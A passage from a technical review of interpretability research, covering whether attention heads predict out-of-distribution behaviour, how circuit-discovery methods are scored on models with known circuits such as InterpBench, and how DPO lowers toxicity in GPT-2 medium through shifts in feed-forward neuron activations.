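To test whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues forced every attention head to attend equally to all positions available to it. This removes the depth-tracking patterns but leaves the rest of the model intact. OOD accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads and rose in models with sign-matching heads. They found the same effects when they replaced each attention pattern with its average, and weaker ones when they ablated one head at a time.

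Li and colleagues conclude that sign-matching heads suppress the nesting rule even though their presence predicts it, but they define the heads differently in the two parts of this claim. For the main predictions, they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar sequences. Ablating the two types had opposite effects when they classified heads by their behaviour on OOD sequences. When they used familiar sequences, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. A head that is sign-matching on familiar data may switch to violation-detecting on OOD data, which could explain at least some of the difference. The suppression result still matters because depth-tracking heads identified on OOD data also predicted nesting, but it does not show that heads classified as sign-matching on familiar data usually suppress the rule.

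The correct answer for every OOD sequence is "false", so OOD accuracy rises whenever a model answers "false" more often, whether or not it has become better at detecting violations. After ablation, accuracy on familiar data fell by only 0.6% on average, so the models were not answering "false" to everything. But a small shift towards "false" on all inputs could change uncertain answers on OOD sequences without changing confident answers on familiar ones. Testing this would require the models' logit differences.

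The effects of ablation on familiar and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar data but become unreliable after a distribution shift. A simpler possibility is that accuracy on familiar data was too high to vary much, which would weaken any correlation. Either way, ablating these heads only on familiar sequences would reveal little about their effect on unfamiliar ones.

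Li and colleagues got a different result in a second experiment, which studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Each model has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should move "does" to the front. It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because these are always the same word in the training sentences. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only the main-clause rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

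Of 79 models with the same architecture and training settings, 59 had at least one head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. These 59 models were more likely to follow the main-clause rule on OOD sentences, and differences in settings cannot explain the link. However, ablating the heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point.

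The familiar sentences are not enough to justify the label "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", because in them a head that finds the main auxiliary looks the same as one that finds the first auxiliary. It is therefore unclear whether the heads represent sentence structure. The correlation with OOD behaviour is real, but it is less clear that an interpretation of the heads explains it. Li and colleagues also describe the suppression effect from the parentheses models as an existence proof rather than a general result.

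### The case for prediction without causation

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen inputs is worthwhile even when the features used for prediction do not cause the behaviour. They compare it to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing any genes. Gene editing can disturb unrelated processes, much as an ablation can put a network into an unnatural state.

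The argument is convincing for some purposes. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model may only need to know that it is likely to fail on certain inputs. A signal that predicts those failures is useful for this decision, even if removing the signal would not prevent them.

But a predictor with no causal role is more likely to fail when conditions change. A depth-tracking head might appear alongside the nesting rule because the same training settings encourage both, and other settings might produce one without the other. The head-based prediction did become less accurate for new settings, falling from 0.85 to 0.73, but it stayed well above chance. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal variables are more reliable predictors, because they predicted whether one model would answer each input correctly, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many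 models had learned.

A correlation across models also cannot show which parts of one model produced a particular output. In the parentheses models, trying to eliminate the nesting rule by removing the sign-matching heads identified on OOD data would have strengthened the rule.

### Many attention patterns can solve one task

Attention patterns are a weak guide to a model's method, partly because very different patterns can solve the same task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict the next symbol in sequences with several types of bracket. An obvious way to predict a closing bracket is for a head to attend to the most recent bracket still open, a pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues reported in 2020, but there are other ways.

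Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate correctly nested brackets of any length even if its attention is uniform. If the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, the second layer can give the two brackets in a matched pair opposite vectors, which cancel when the attention head averages over the sequence. Only the brackets still open contribute to the result, and the feed-forward block can identify the deepest one. The attention pattern shows none of this, because all the useful structure is in the vectors being averaged and in the feed-forward block that processes the result.

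More generally, they show that when the first layer of a two-layer model passes on only type and depth, matched pairs must cancel in this way for the model to predict perfectly at every length. They call this the balance condition. Many attention patterns satisfy it, and most do not resemble a search for the last open bracket.

Standard training also produced varied patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences shorter than 28 symbols, using two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on familiar data. Wen and colleagues then compared the second-layer attention patterns of models from 40 random initialisations on the same input, adding up the squared differences between corresponding attention weights:

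$$\text{Variation}(A_1, A_2) = \sum_{i,j} (A_{1,ij} - A_{2,ij})^2$$

The average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. When Wen and colleagues let the first layer pass on only the type and depth of each bracket, the average fell to 0.24.

The comparison with random patterns needs some care because a score of 2.20 over a whole sequence could come from one large difference or many small ones. Two patterns that agree everywhere except at one position, where each puts all its attention on a different token, already differ by 2. The score also doesn't show whether the models use different algorithms, since they might compensate elsewhere for differences in attention. It does show that the attention pattern in one trained model is unlikely to be a reliable description of another.

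The balance condition was more useful for predicting OOD performance. Wen and colleagues tested models on sequences of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long as those in training. Models in which matched pairs cancelled less well were less accurate. The researchers then penalised models during training for any change in their predictions when a complete set of nested brackets was added before the sequence. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long sequences. Balance depends on how the attention weights and the vectors they combine work together, so an analyst who looked only at the attention weights would miss it.

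Wen and colleagues prove that pruning a sufficiently large random transformer can produce two models that compute different functions but share any one chosen weight matrix. A method that inspects only that matrix therefore cannot determine which function a model computes. The theorem doesn't show that training commonly produces such pairs, and it doesn't apply to methods that intervene on a component and measure the effect on the whole model.

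### Combining two attention layers to copy unfamiliar sequences

Sometimes a small model also shows why a mechanism works beyond its training data. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained transformers without feed-forward blocks to copy repeated segments of random tokens. When a sequence contains "A B C" and later "A B", the model should predict "C". The two-layer model had one head per layer and learned to do this in three steps:

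1. At "C", the first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about "B" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "B", the second-layer head looks for an earlier position where the first head wrote "B", and finds "C".
3. The second-layer head copies "C" to the output.

The first head is a previous-token head and the second is an induction head. The second depends on the first, because without it the stream at "C" would not encode which token came before.

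The model's weights show how the two heads work together. Let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that determines what the first head writes, and $W_{QK}$ the matrix that the second head uses to compare positions. With vectors written as columns, the part of the second head's score that matches the current token $t$ with the token before position $s$ is

$$x_t^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, x_{s-1} \approx \lambda\, x_t^\top x_{s-1}$$

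The approximation holds if the product of the two matrices is close to a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix. The score is then highest when the two tokens are the same, whatever they are. The model does not need to have learned which tokens usually follow one another, so it can copy sequences it has never seen.

In training, repeated segments were 10 to 19 tokens long, and some tokens were much more common than others. In the OOD test, segments were 25 tokens long and all tokens were equally common. At first, the model learned only to predict common tokens, which helped on in-distribution data but not on OOD data. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors on both fell sharply. At the same time, the matrix product developed a strong diagonal, as the explanation predicts. A one-layer model never learned more than to predict common tokens.

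The simultaneous changes are only a correlation, but the one-layer model's failure is stronger evidence. A one-layer model cannot implement this mechanism because none of its heads can use an earlier head's output. The longer repeated segments made the OOD test easier in one respect, since they give the model more evidence that it should copy. The two-layer model's final error was lower on OOD data than on familiar data. The test also used no new tokens, so the results do not show that the model could copy symbols outside its training vocabulary.

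Whether the model learned to copy depended on how varied its training data was. Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool and varied the pool's size. With fewer than 740 segments, models failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. They could still memorise small pools and do well on familiar data, but their attention patterns were very different from those of models that had learned the rule. As with the parentheses models, good performance on familiar data was not enough to tell which method a model had learned.

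### Does softmax attention cause OOD failures?

In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trace an OOD failure to a specific operation inside attention. They trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a list was positive, or whether at least one was. In a second task, the models saw input-output pairs from a linear function, $f(x) = ax + b$, and had to predict the output for a new input. Most results come from a 12-layer model with 22.5 million parameters, trained on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

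The models did well on familiar data and, in the first task, on lists much longer than those in training. But a single very large number could make their predictions wrong. When a list contained 70, for example, the model put nearly all its attention on that number and answered that every number was positive, though some were negative. Naim and colleagues checked that the models could still identify the sign of each number in such lists, so the error arose when the models combined the numbers.

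They blame softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so differences between scores grow exponentially. If the highest of $n$ scores exceeds every other by at least $\delta$, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\delta}}$$

A large gap makes a head ignore most of its input, but the size needed depends on the length of the list. Naim and colleagues say that a gap of about 4 is enough to bring the largest weight close to 1, which holds only for short lists. At that gap, the formula gives 0.93 with 5 tokens but only 0.58 with 40. A gap of 8 raises the weight for 40 tokens to 0.99.

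They also argue that large numbers inevitably produce such gaps, because the models represent a number by multiplying a fixed vector by its value. This step is less secure because, depending on the head's weights, a large number could receive a very negative score as easily as a very positive one, and the head would then ignore it. Standard GPT-2 models also normalise each vector before attention, which removes much of the difference in size, and they do not account for this. The observed attention patterns are better evidence of the concentration than the argument that it is inevitable.

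### What attention-only models can show

To find out which components caused the failure, Naim and colleagues trained some models without feed-forward blocks (MLPs) and others without attention. The attention-only models learned the tasks about as well as full transformers and failed in the same way, while the models without attention could not learn from the examples in the prompt. Naim and colleagues conclude that the failure "cannot be attributed to the MLP".

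The attention-only models show that attention is enough to produce the failure, but they do not rule out a role for feed-forward blocks when they are present. The full model learned different weights, and its feed-forward blocks change the vectors that later heads read. Those changes could make a large number more prominent, less prominent, or neither. The models without attention do not settle the question either, because feed-forward blocks process each position separately and cannot combine examples by themselves.

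Activation patching could test the full model directly by running it on a list containing 70 and a negative number, then on the same list with 2 in place of 70. The correct answer is the same for both. Copying the attention weights from the second run into the first would test whether correct weights are enough to repair the answer. The same test could then be done with the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead. If both patches worked, it would be misleading to attribute the error to attention alone.

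Naim and colleagues have better evidence from changing softmax itself. They replaced its exponential with a function that grows more slowly:

$$g(z) = (1 + b|z|)^{\text{sgn}(z)\,n}$$

Here $z$ is the attention score, $\text{sgn}(z)$ is its sign, and the model learns $b$ and $n$ during training. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 10. Softmax gives the second about 8,100 times the weight of the first. With $b = 1$ and $n = 2$, the new function reduces this ratio to about 30, so the first token still contributes.

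Models trained with this function made fewer errors on lists with large numbers and on unfamiliar linear functions. Because the architecture was otherwise the same, this supports the claim that softmax contributes to the failure. But they still performed poorly when both the inputs and the functions changed substantially. Several other alternatives to softmax, including versions that reduce the differences between scores, did not consistently help, so the new function may help for reasons other than reducing concentration.

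Naim and colleagues also trained two language models with 114 million parameters on web text, one with softmax and one with the new function. The new function reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.86 to 19.73 on familiar web text and from 24.58 to 22.07 on Wikipedia. Perplexity was about 12% higher on Wikipedia than on web text for both models, so these figures do not show that the new function made the model more robust to the shift.

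Attention can also fail by spreading too evenly across examples. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a single softmax attention layer with no feed-forward block. Each input is one of $K$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the model must find earlier examples with the same vector as the query. After training the layer, they replace the familiar vectors with a new set of $K$ perpendicular vectors and derive the resulting error. If the new vectors are perpendicular to all the familiar ones, every attention score is zero, so the layer weights all the examples equally and does no better than guessing.

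The layer can fail even if the new vectors are combinations of familiar ones. Suppose it was trained on two vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and then receives

$$u_1 = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

According to Deng and colleagues' formula, a query of $u_2$ works as well as a familiar vector. A query of $u_1$ gives equal scores to $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the layer cannot separate relevant examples from irrelevant ones. This is because the trained layer uses the difference between $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $u_1$ contains equal amounts of both. A general measure of how far a prompt is from the training data would not distinguish the two queries, because both lie in the same plane as the familiar vectors.

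The two studies are compatible, since one changes the size of the inputs and the other changes their direction. But they show that locating a failure in attention does not explain it, because the head attends too much to one token in one case and cannot attend to the right token in the other. Spreading attention more evenly might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

### What carries over to large pretrained models

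Induction heads are the clearest example of a component found in small models that also matters in large ones. Song and colleagues looked for them in eight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They ranked the attention heads by how strongly each showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, then removed the top 50 by setting their attention weights to zero. As a control, they removed 50 randomly chosen heads.

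Song and colleagues tested language models on indirect object identification and on sorting words into categories, such as "sport" or "animal", based on examples. In an out-of-distribution version of each task, arbitrary symbols replaced the names or category labels. Removing induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on the symbol versions but had little effect on the normal ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the models can rely on memorised knowledge for normal prompts but need induction heads to work out what the symbols mean.

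This is good evidence that the heads matter for symbol prompts, especially because the method for choosing them did not use the tasks. It is weaker evidence that they do nothing on normal prompts, where they could add to the right answer's lead without changing which answer ranks highest.

Results on mathematical word problems also complicate the contrast. Song and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and on a version of it with new numbers and with symbols in place of names and objects. The table shows the model's accuracy after they removed different numbers of attention heads.

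| Heads removed | GSM8K, induction heads | GSM8K, random heads | Symbol version, induction heads | Symbol version, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 150 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 250 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Removing 150 heads sharply reduced accuracy only on the symbol version, but removing 250 left it equally low on both. In Llama 2 70B, removing just 50 heads reduced accuracy on both versions. Solving these problems in steps requires the model to reuse earlier results, so it may need to copy even when the wording is familiar. An analyst who tested the removal of only one number of heads could reach very different conclusions, depending on the number chosen, about whether the heads matter mainly for OOD prompts.

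Song and colleagues also found signs that large models combine heads in a similar way to the two-layer model. In a copying test, swapping the $W_{QK}$ matrices of different induction heads only slightly reduced the probability of the right answer, while replacing them with matrices from random heads reduced it much more. Many heads seem to pass information to each other through a shared set of directions, so copying in a large model depends on a group of partly interchangeable heads rather than a single pair.

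After Naim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the number-list task, it could handle large numbers but not lists longer than those in its fine-tuning data, which is the opposite of the problem they found in small models. Llama also uses softmax attention, so softmax alone does not make failure on large numbers inevitable. The difference may come from how the models represent numbers, since Llama reads them as text tokens, while the small models read them as vectors whose length grows with the number. Naim and colleagues argue that scale does not explain the failure because larger models also struggle, but trouble with long lists may not have the same cause as trouble with large numbers.

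Li and colleagues' approach would be hard to apply to large models, because developers rarely train one more than a few times. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to have less distinct roles at larger scales. An alternative that needs less compute would be to fine-tune one pretrained model many times with different seeds and check whether each version's components predict how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. All the versions would start with the same pretrained components, so this could show how fine-tuning affects OOD behaviour but not how much that behaviour depends on the original training run.

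## Scoring attribution methods on models whose circuit is known

Researchers can count an attribution method's mistakes only on a model whose circuit they already know. Circuits that people have worked out by hand are a poor substitute for known ones. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used resample ablation to test the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, one component at a time. Ablating a component inside the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for one outside it, and some outside components had more effect than some inside ones. A method that disagrees with this circuit could therefore be right. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model that implements a circuit they choose.

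### Building a circuit into a model

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and feed-forward blocks can do. One example outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It needs two components:

1. A feed-forward block in the first layer writes 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
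2. An attention head in the second layer averages these values over the current position and all earlier ones.

On the sequence "x a x b", the block writes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the head outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. In its simplest form, the circuit is a chain of three edges that runs from the token encoding to the block, then to the head, then to the output.

The circuits in Tracr's compiled models are known exactly, but these models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method could do well just by finding the nonzero ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train new networks that follow the same programs. They assigned each component of the compiled model to a component of the new network, left the rest of the new network's components unassigned, and trained it with three losses.

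Write $N(b;\, V \leftarrow s)$ for the network's output on a base input $b$ when component $V$ takes its value from another input $s$, and $P(b;\, V \leftarrow s)$ for the compiled model's output after the same swap. If $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$ and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, the losses are:

- **Swaps inside the circuit:** $\ell\big(P(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\, N(b;\, V' \leftarrow s)\big)$, where $V'$ is the network's counterpart of $V$.
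- **Swaps outside the circuit:** $\ell\big(y_b,\, N(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$, where $U$ is an unassigned component.
- **No swap:** $\ell\big(y_b,\, N(b)\big)$.

For example, let $b$ be "a a a x" and $s$ be "x x a a". The correct final output for $b$ is 1/4. Replacing the block's output with its output on $s$ should change the network's answer to 1/2, as it would in the program, while doing the same to an unassigned head should leave the answer at 1/4. When Gupta and colleagues left out the loss for swaps outside the circuit, unassigned components affected the output. They call the full procedure strict interchange intervention training.

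The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models. Of these, 85 come from compiled programs and one implements a simplified indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until every swap on the validation data had the required effect.

These circuits are still an imperfect ground truth, because the training swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so several of them could still affect the output together. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unassigned components with their averages, the fraction model's output was never within 0.05 of the original and was within 0.25 only 84% of the time, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. For the 69 models they added later, they swapped random groups of unassigned components together to discourage such joint effects.

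### Counting right and wrong edges

Suppose the fraction model has two layers with four heads each. Counting the token encoding and the output as endpoints, it has 54 possible edges, of which three belong to the circuit. A method ranks all 54 by importance and puts the three true edges in second, fourth and sixth place. If the researcher keeps the top four, two are true positives and two are false positives:

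$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{2}{51} \approx 0.04, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{2}{4}$$

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of true edges that the method selects. Precision is the share of selected edges that are true.

To avoid depending on one cut-off, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Here the method gets six of the 3 × 51 = 153 such pairs wrong, so its AUROC is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even though only one of its top three edges is in the circuit. AUROC can be high despite such mistakes because most false edges are easy to rank near the bottom.

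### How the methods compare

Gupta and colleagues scored five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, attribution patching, attribution patching with integrated gradients, learned masks on components, and learned masks on edges. ACDC patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. The table compares ACDC's AUROC with the other methods'. The last column is the chance that ACDC's score on a random model exceeds the other method's score on a random model, so 0.5 means no difference.

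| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Learned masks on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Learned masks on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat plain attribution patching and component masks. Its lead over edge masks was tiny and would not be significant after a standard correction for the study's ten pairwise comparisons. The p-value for that lead is small probably because the test was paired, and a paired test can detect a slight but consistent advantage on the same models. The paper names an unpaired test, but its smallest p-value, 0.000031, is 2/2¹⁶, the lowest that a paired signed-rank test on 16 models can give.

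The methods look worse when measured by precision and recall. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran the five methods on 16 cases, 15 of them from InterpBench. The median circuit contained 5.7% of the model's edges. The table shows median results when each method could keep no more edges than the true circuit has.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
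| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Learned masks on edges | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Learned masks on components | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Even when limited to the correct circuit size, every method typically missed at least two-fifths of the true edges. The AUROC ranking also depended on which points Tan and colleagues used to draw the curve. Integrated gradients had the highest median AUROC when the curve used ten fixed circuit sizes, and ACDC had the highest when it used every available cut-off.

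InterpBench also has fewer distinct circuits than models. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its 86 models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective.

Known circuits can also serve as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 25 models with labelled circuits and used it to predict circuits in the 16 held-out cases. The network's median AUROC was 0.946, but its precision at the true circuit size was only 0.53. On average, it ranked true edges better than component masks did, but circuits from the masks reproduced the models' behaviour better.

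Researchers can usually score attribution methods on pretrained models only by the models' behaviour, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Arora and colleagues used. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which puts 13 discovery methods behind one interface and accepts users' own data. Its developers had tested six of the methods on several model families and the other seven only on GPT-2's indirect-object task. Two of the six need no matched second prompt, which could help when a failing prompt has no obvious familiar counterpart. Seth and colleagues note that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, so the toolkit reports several measures of circuit quality.

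### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model. They gave each circuit two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts:

- **Faithfulness, $F$,** measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. It is the negative of the average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
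- **Held-out behaviour, $Q$,** is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes. For the year task, it is instead how often the circuit gives a valid later year.

The worse circuit, $W$, is the one with the lower $Q$, and the better one is $B$. Faithfulness misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

To calculate $Q$, Geng and colleagues always used resample ablation for everything outside the circuit. For $F$, they tried resample, mean and zero ablation.

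One study started with human-identified circuits for four tasks: the indirect-object and year tasks, completing Python documentation, and predicting acronyms. It swapped some of each circuit's components or edges for others from outside the circuit. When these edited circuits were compared in pairs, faithfulness under resampling gave the worse circuit the better score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. No discovery method was involved, so these errors came from the scoring itself.

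Errors were more common among circuits that discovery methods found for the same four tasks. The table shows how often the worse of two circuits from the same method scored higher on faithfulness.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |

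An uninformative score would misrank up to half the pairs, so faithfulness was still a useful guide under resampling. When activations were replaced with averages or zeros instead, it was sometimes little better than chance. Under resampling, logit difference and probability difference gave error rates similar to those for KL divergence.

A method that finds good circuits can still have a high rate in the table, because circuits that are all good are hard to rank. The indirect-object circuits that integrated gradients produced, for example, agreed with GPT-2 on 98% of held-out prompts on average. When faithfulness under resampling misranked two integrated-gradients circuits, the worse one's $Q$ was only 1.1 percentage points lower on average. Each score used 100 prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt this difference is about three answers in 300, and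 some of the misrankings are probably noise.

Other errors were too large for noise to explain. In one InterpBench model, which swaps neighbouring elements of a sequence, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with edited versions of it. With zero ablation, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons, and that circuit's $Q$ was 61 points lower on average.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which replacing signals from the rest of the model changes what the circuit's components compute. A circuit may then score well because it happens to work well with the replacement signals, as the indirect-object circuit did on prompts that repeat both names.

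To test the explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. This shows that the replacements affect the ranking. But the search tried up to 50 sets per pair, and the result is weaker evidence for the explanation if the same search would often overturn a correct ranking too.

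The definition of "worse" is also a problem. $Q$ comes from running the circuit with resampled signals around it, so it is subject to context distortion too. Part of the rise under average and zero ablation may simply reflect their disagreement with resampling, which is treated as correct by definition. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its actual mechanism. Their results are good evidence that faithfulness scores can conflict, but weaker evidence about which circuit is closer to that mechanism.

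### How realistic the test models are

A method's score on InterpBench is useful only if it is informative about models that were not built around a known circuit. Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their models are realistic. In the fraction model, the distribution of weights in one feed-forward matrix was close to that of an ordinarily trained model, with a KL divergence of 0.16, compared with 6.87 for Tracr's version. They also measured accuracy after removing the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. Across five tasks, the accuracies of ordinary models correlated at 0.80 with those of InterpBench models and at 0.57 with those of Tracr models.

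But each InterpBench model does only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. The training also forces the computation into a few components, while GPT-2's indirect-object circuit seems to be more spread out. And the models compiled from programs have no normalisation layers, so tests on them miss the errors in direct attribution caused by changes in the scaling factor $\rho$.

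Gupta and colleagues reply that InterpBench is a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on large ones. Their argument is less convincing for gradient-based methods. They found very small gradients in their models, possibly because training continued until every swap worked perfectly, and they suggest this explains attribution patching's poor results. A method could therefore fail on InterpBench because of how the models were trained and still work on an ordinary model.

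Good results on InterpBench also don't guarantee equally good results elsewhere. Among discovered circuits, Geng and colleagues found misranking rates under resampling of 18.0% on the pretrained models and 8.7% on InterpBench. The tasks differed too, so the gap may not be due to pretraining. InterpBench may be most useful for exposing specific faults in a method, which researchers can then look for in larger models.

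### A test for unfamiliar inputs and for DPO

None of the benchmarks described here scores attribution on inputs outside the discovery distribution, or on a model before and after DPO. InterpBench's training keeps unassigned components from affecting the answer, but only on the task's own inputs. On other inputs, the known circuit may no longer be the correct attribution, so researchers could not simply test the same models on them.

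A better test would build in a fault that only unfamiliar inputs trigger. In the fraction program, for example, the feed-forward block could also write 1 for the token "y", which would never appear in the discovery prompts. On "y a x b", the model would then output 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 instead of the correct 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The researcher would train with swaps on both kinds of prompt, so that the circuit is known for both, and then test whether each method identifies the component that caused the error. Only the head writes to the output, so direct attribution would attribute the error to the head, while patching should identify the block. In a second version of the model, the fault would be in the head, which might give too much weight to any "y". A third version with no fault would show how often a method identifies a working component as faulty.

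DPO is harder to test because the training itself determines which weights change. One solution is to start from a model with a known circuit, freeze all but one component, and run DPO on pairs of one-token answers. Any change in behaviour must then start in that component, though later components' outputs will also change. Attribution methods would have to identify the component from activations and outputs alone, since comparing the weights would reveal it.

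DPO restricted to one component may behave differently from ordinary DPO, which can spread small changes across the whole network. Researchers could test ordinary DPO too in a very small model. A two-layer model with four attention heads and one feed-forward block per layer has only ten components. If DPO trained all ten and left the embeddings frozen, a researcher could restore the original weights of every possible subset and measure the behaviour of each of the 1,024 resulting models. This would show which weight changes matter, alone or together, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

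## How DPO changes feed-forward neurons in the toxicity experiments

Two studies have traced, neuron by neuron, how DPO reduces toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, proposed that DPO steers a model's activations away from a small set of neurons that promote toxic words. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later measured the contribution of those neurons and found that it was only a minor part of the effect.

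### Training on Wikipedia prompts, testing on toxic ones

Both teams used 24,576 preference pairs built from sentences in Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each sentence, the preferred response was the continuation that GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) produced by always choosing the most probable next token. The rejected response came from PPLM, a method that pushes a model's activations towards a chosen attribute, here toxicity, as it generates text.

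The experiments tested the models on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they tend to elicit extremely toxic text. Given the prompt "Holy", for example, the original GPT-2 medium continued with a swear word, while the DPO-trained model continued with "cow".

The toxic prompts are OOD relative to the preference data, whose prompts are all Wikipedia sentences. They may not be OOD relative to GPT-2's pretraining text, which came from the web. The experiments therefore test whether a preference learned on one kind of prompt carries over to another, rather than how a model handles unfamiliar language. The neuron measurements below also come from the toxic prompts, and would need to be repeated on the Wikipedia sentences to find out whether the same neurons matter on familiar prompts.

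The preferred responses were already close to what GPT-2 medium would have generated, so the pairs mostly trained it to avoid the dispreferred ones. The squeezing effect would probably help here, because it raises the probability of the most likely response, which is the preferred one. Preference data written by people would not have this advantage.

Lee and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, and Yang and colleagues used an open model called Detoxify. Both classifiers give a number between 0 and 1, but the original GPT-2 medium scored 0.453 on Perspective API and 0.545 on Detoxify, so readers should compare scores only within a study.

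### The offset account

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, using 561,808 labelled examples. The probe's input was GPT-2 medium's last-layer residual stream, averaged over all positions, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 feed-forward neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. When they projected these vectors onto the vocabulary, many of the top tokens were swear words, insults or sexual terms.

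Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's residual stream lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. These results show that the directions affect toxic output, but not that DPO works through them, because an intervention can change behaviour through a mechanism that training did not use.

After DPO, the model's toxicity score was 0.208, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen only from 21.7 to 23.34. Its weights had barely changed. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction), and the toxic value vectors were almost unchanged.

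What had changed was how strongly the model activated them. On the toxic prompts, the average activations of the most toxic neurons fell. Lee and colleagues explained this by a shift in the residual stream that these neurons read. If $x$ is the stream at some layer in the original model and $x'$ the stream at the same point after DPO, the shift is

$$\delta = x' - x$$

and they call it an offset. It was similar across prompts and moved the stream out of the region where the toxic neurons activate.

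For example, a neuron whose key vector has a dot product of 1.0 with the stream before DPO has an activation of 0.84 under GELU, GPT-2's activation function. If the offset reduces the dot product to −0.5, the activation becomes −0.15, and the neuron slightly suppresses the words it used to promote, even though its key and value vectors haven't changed.

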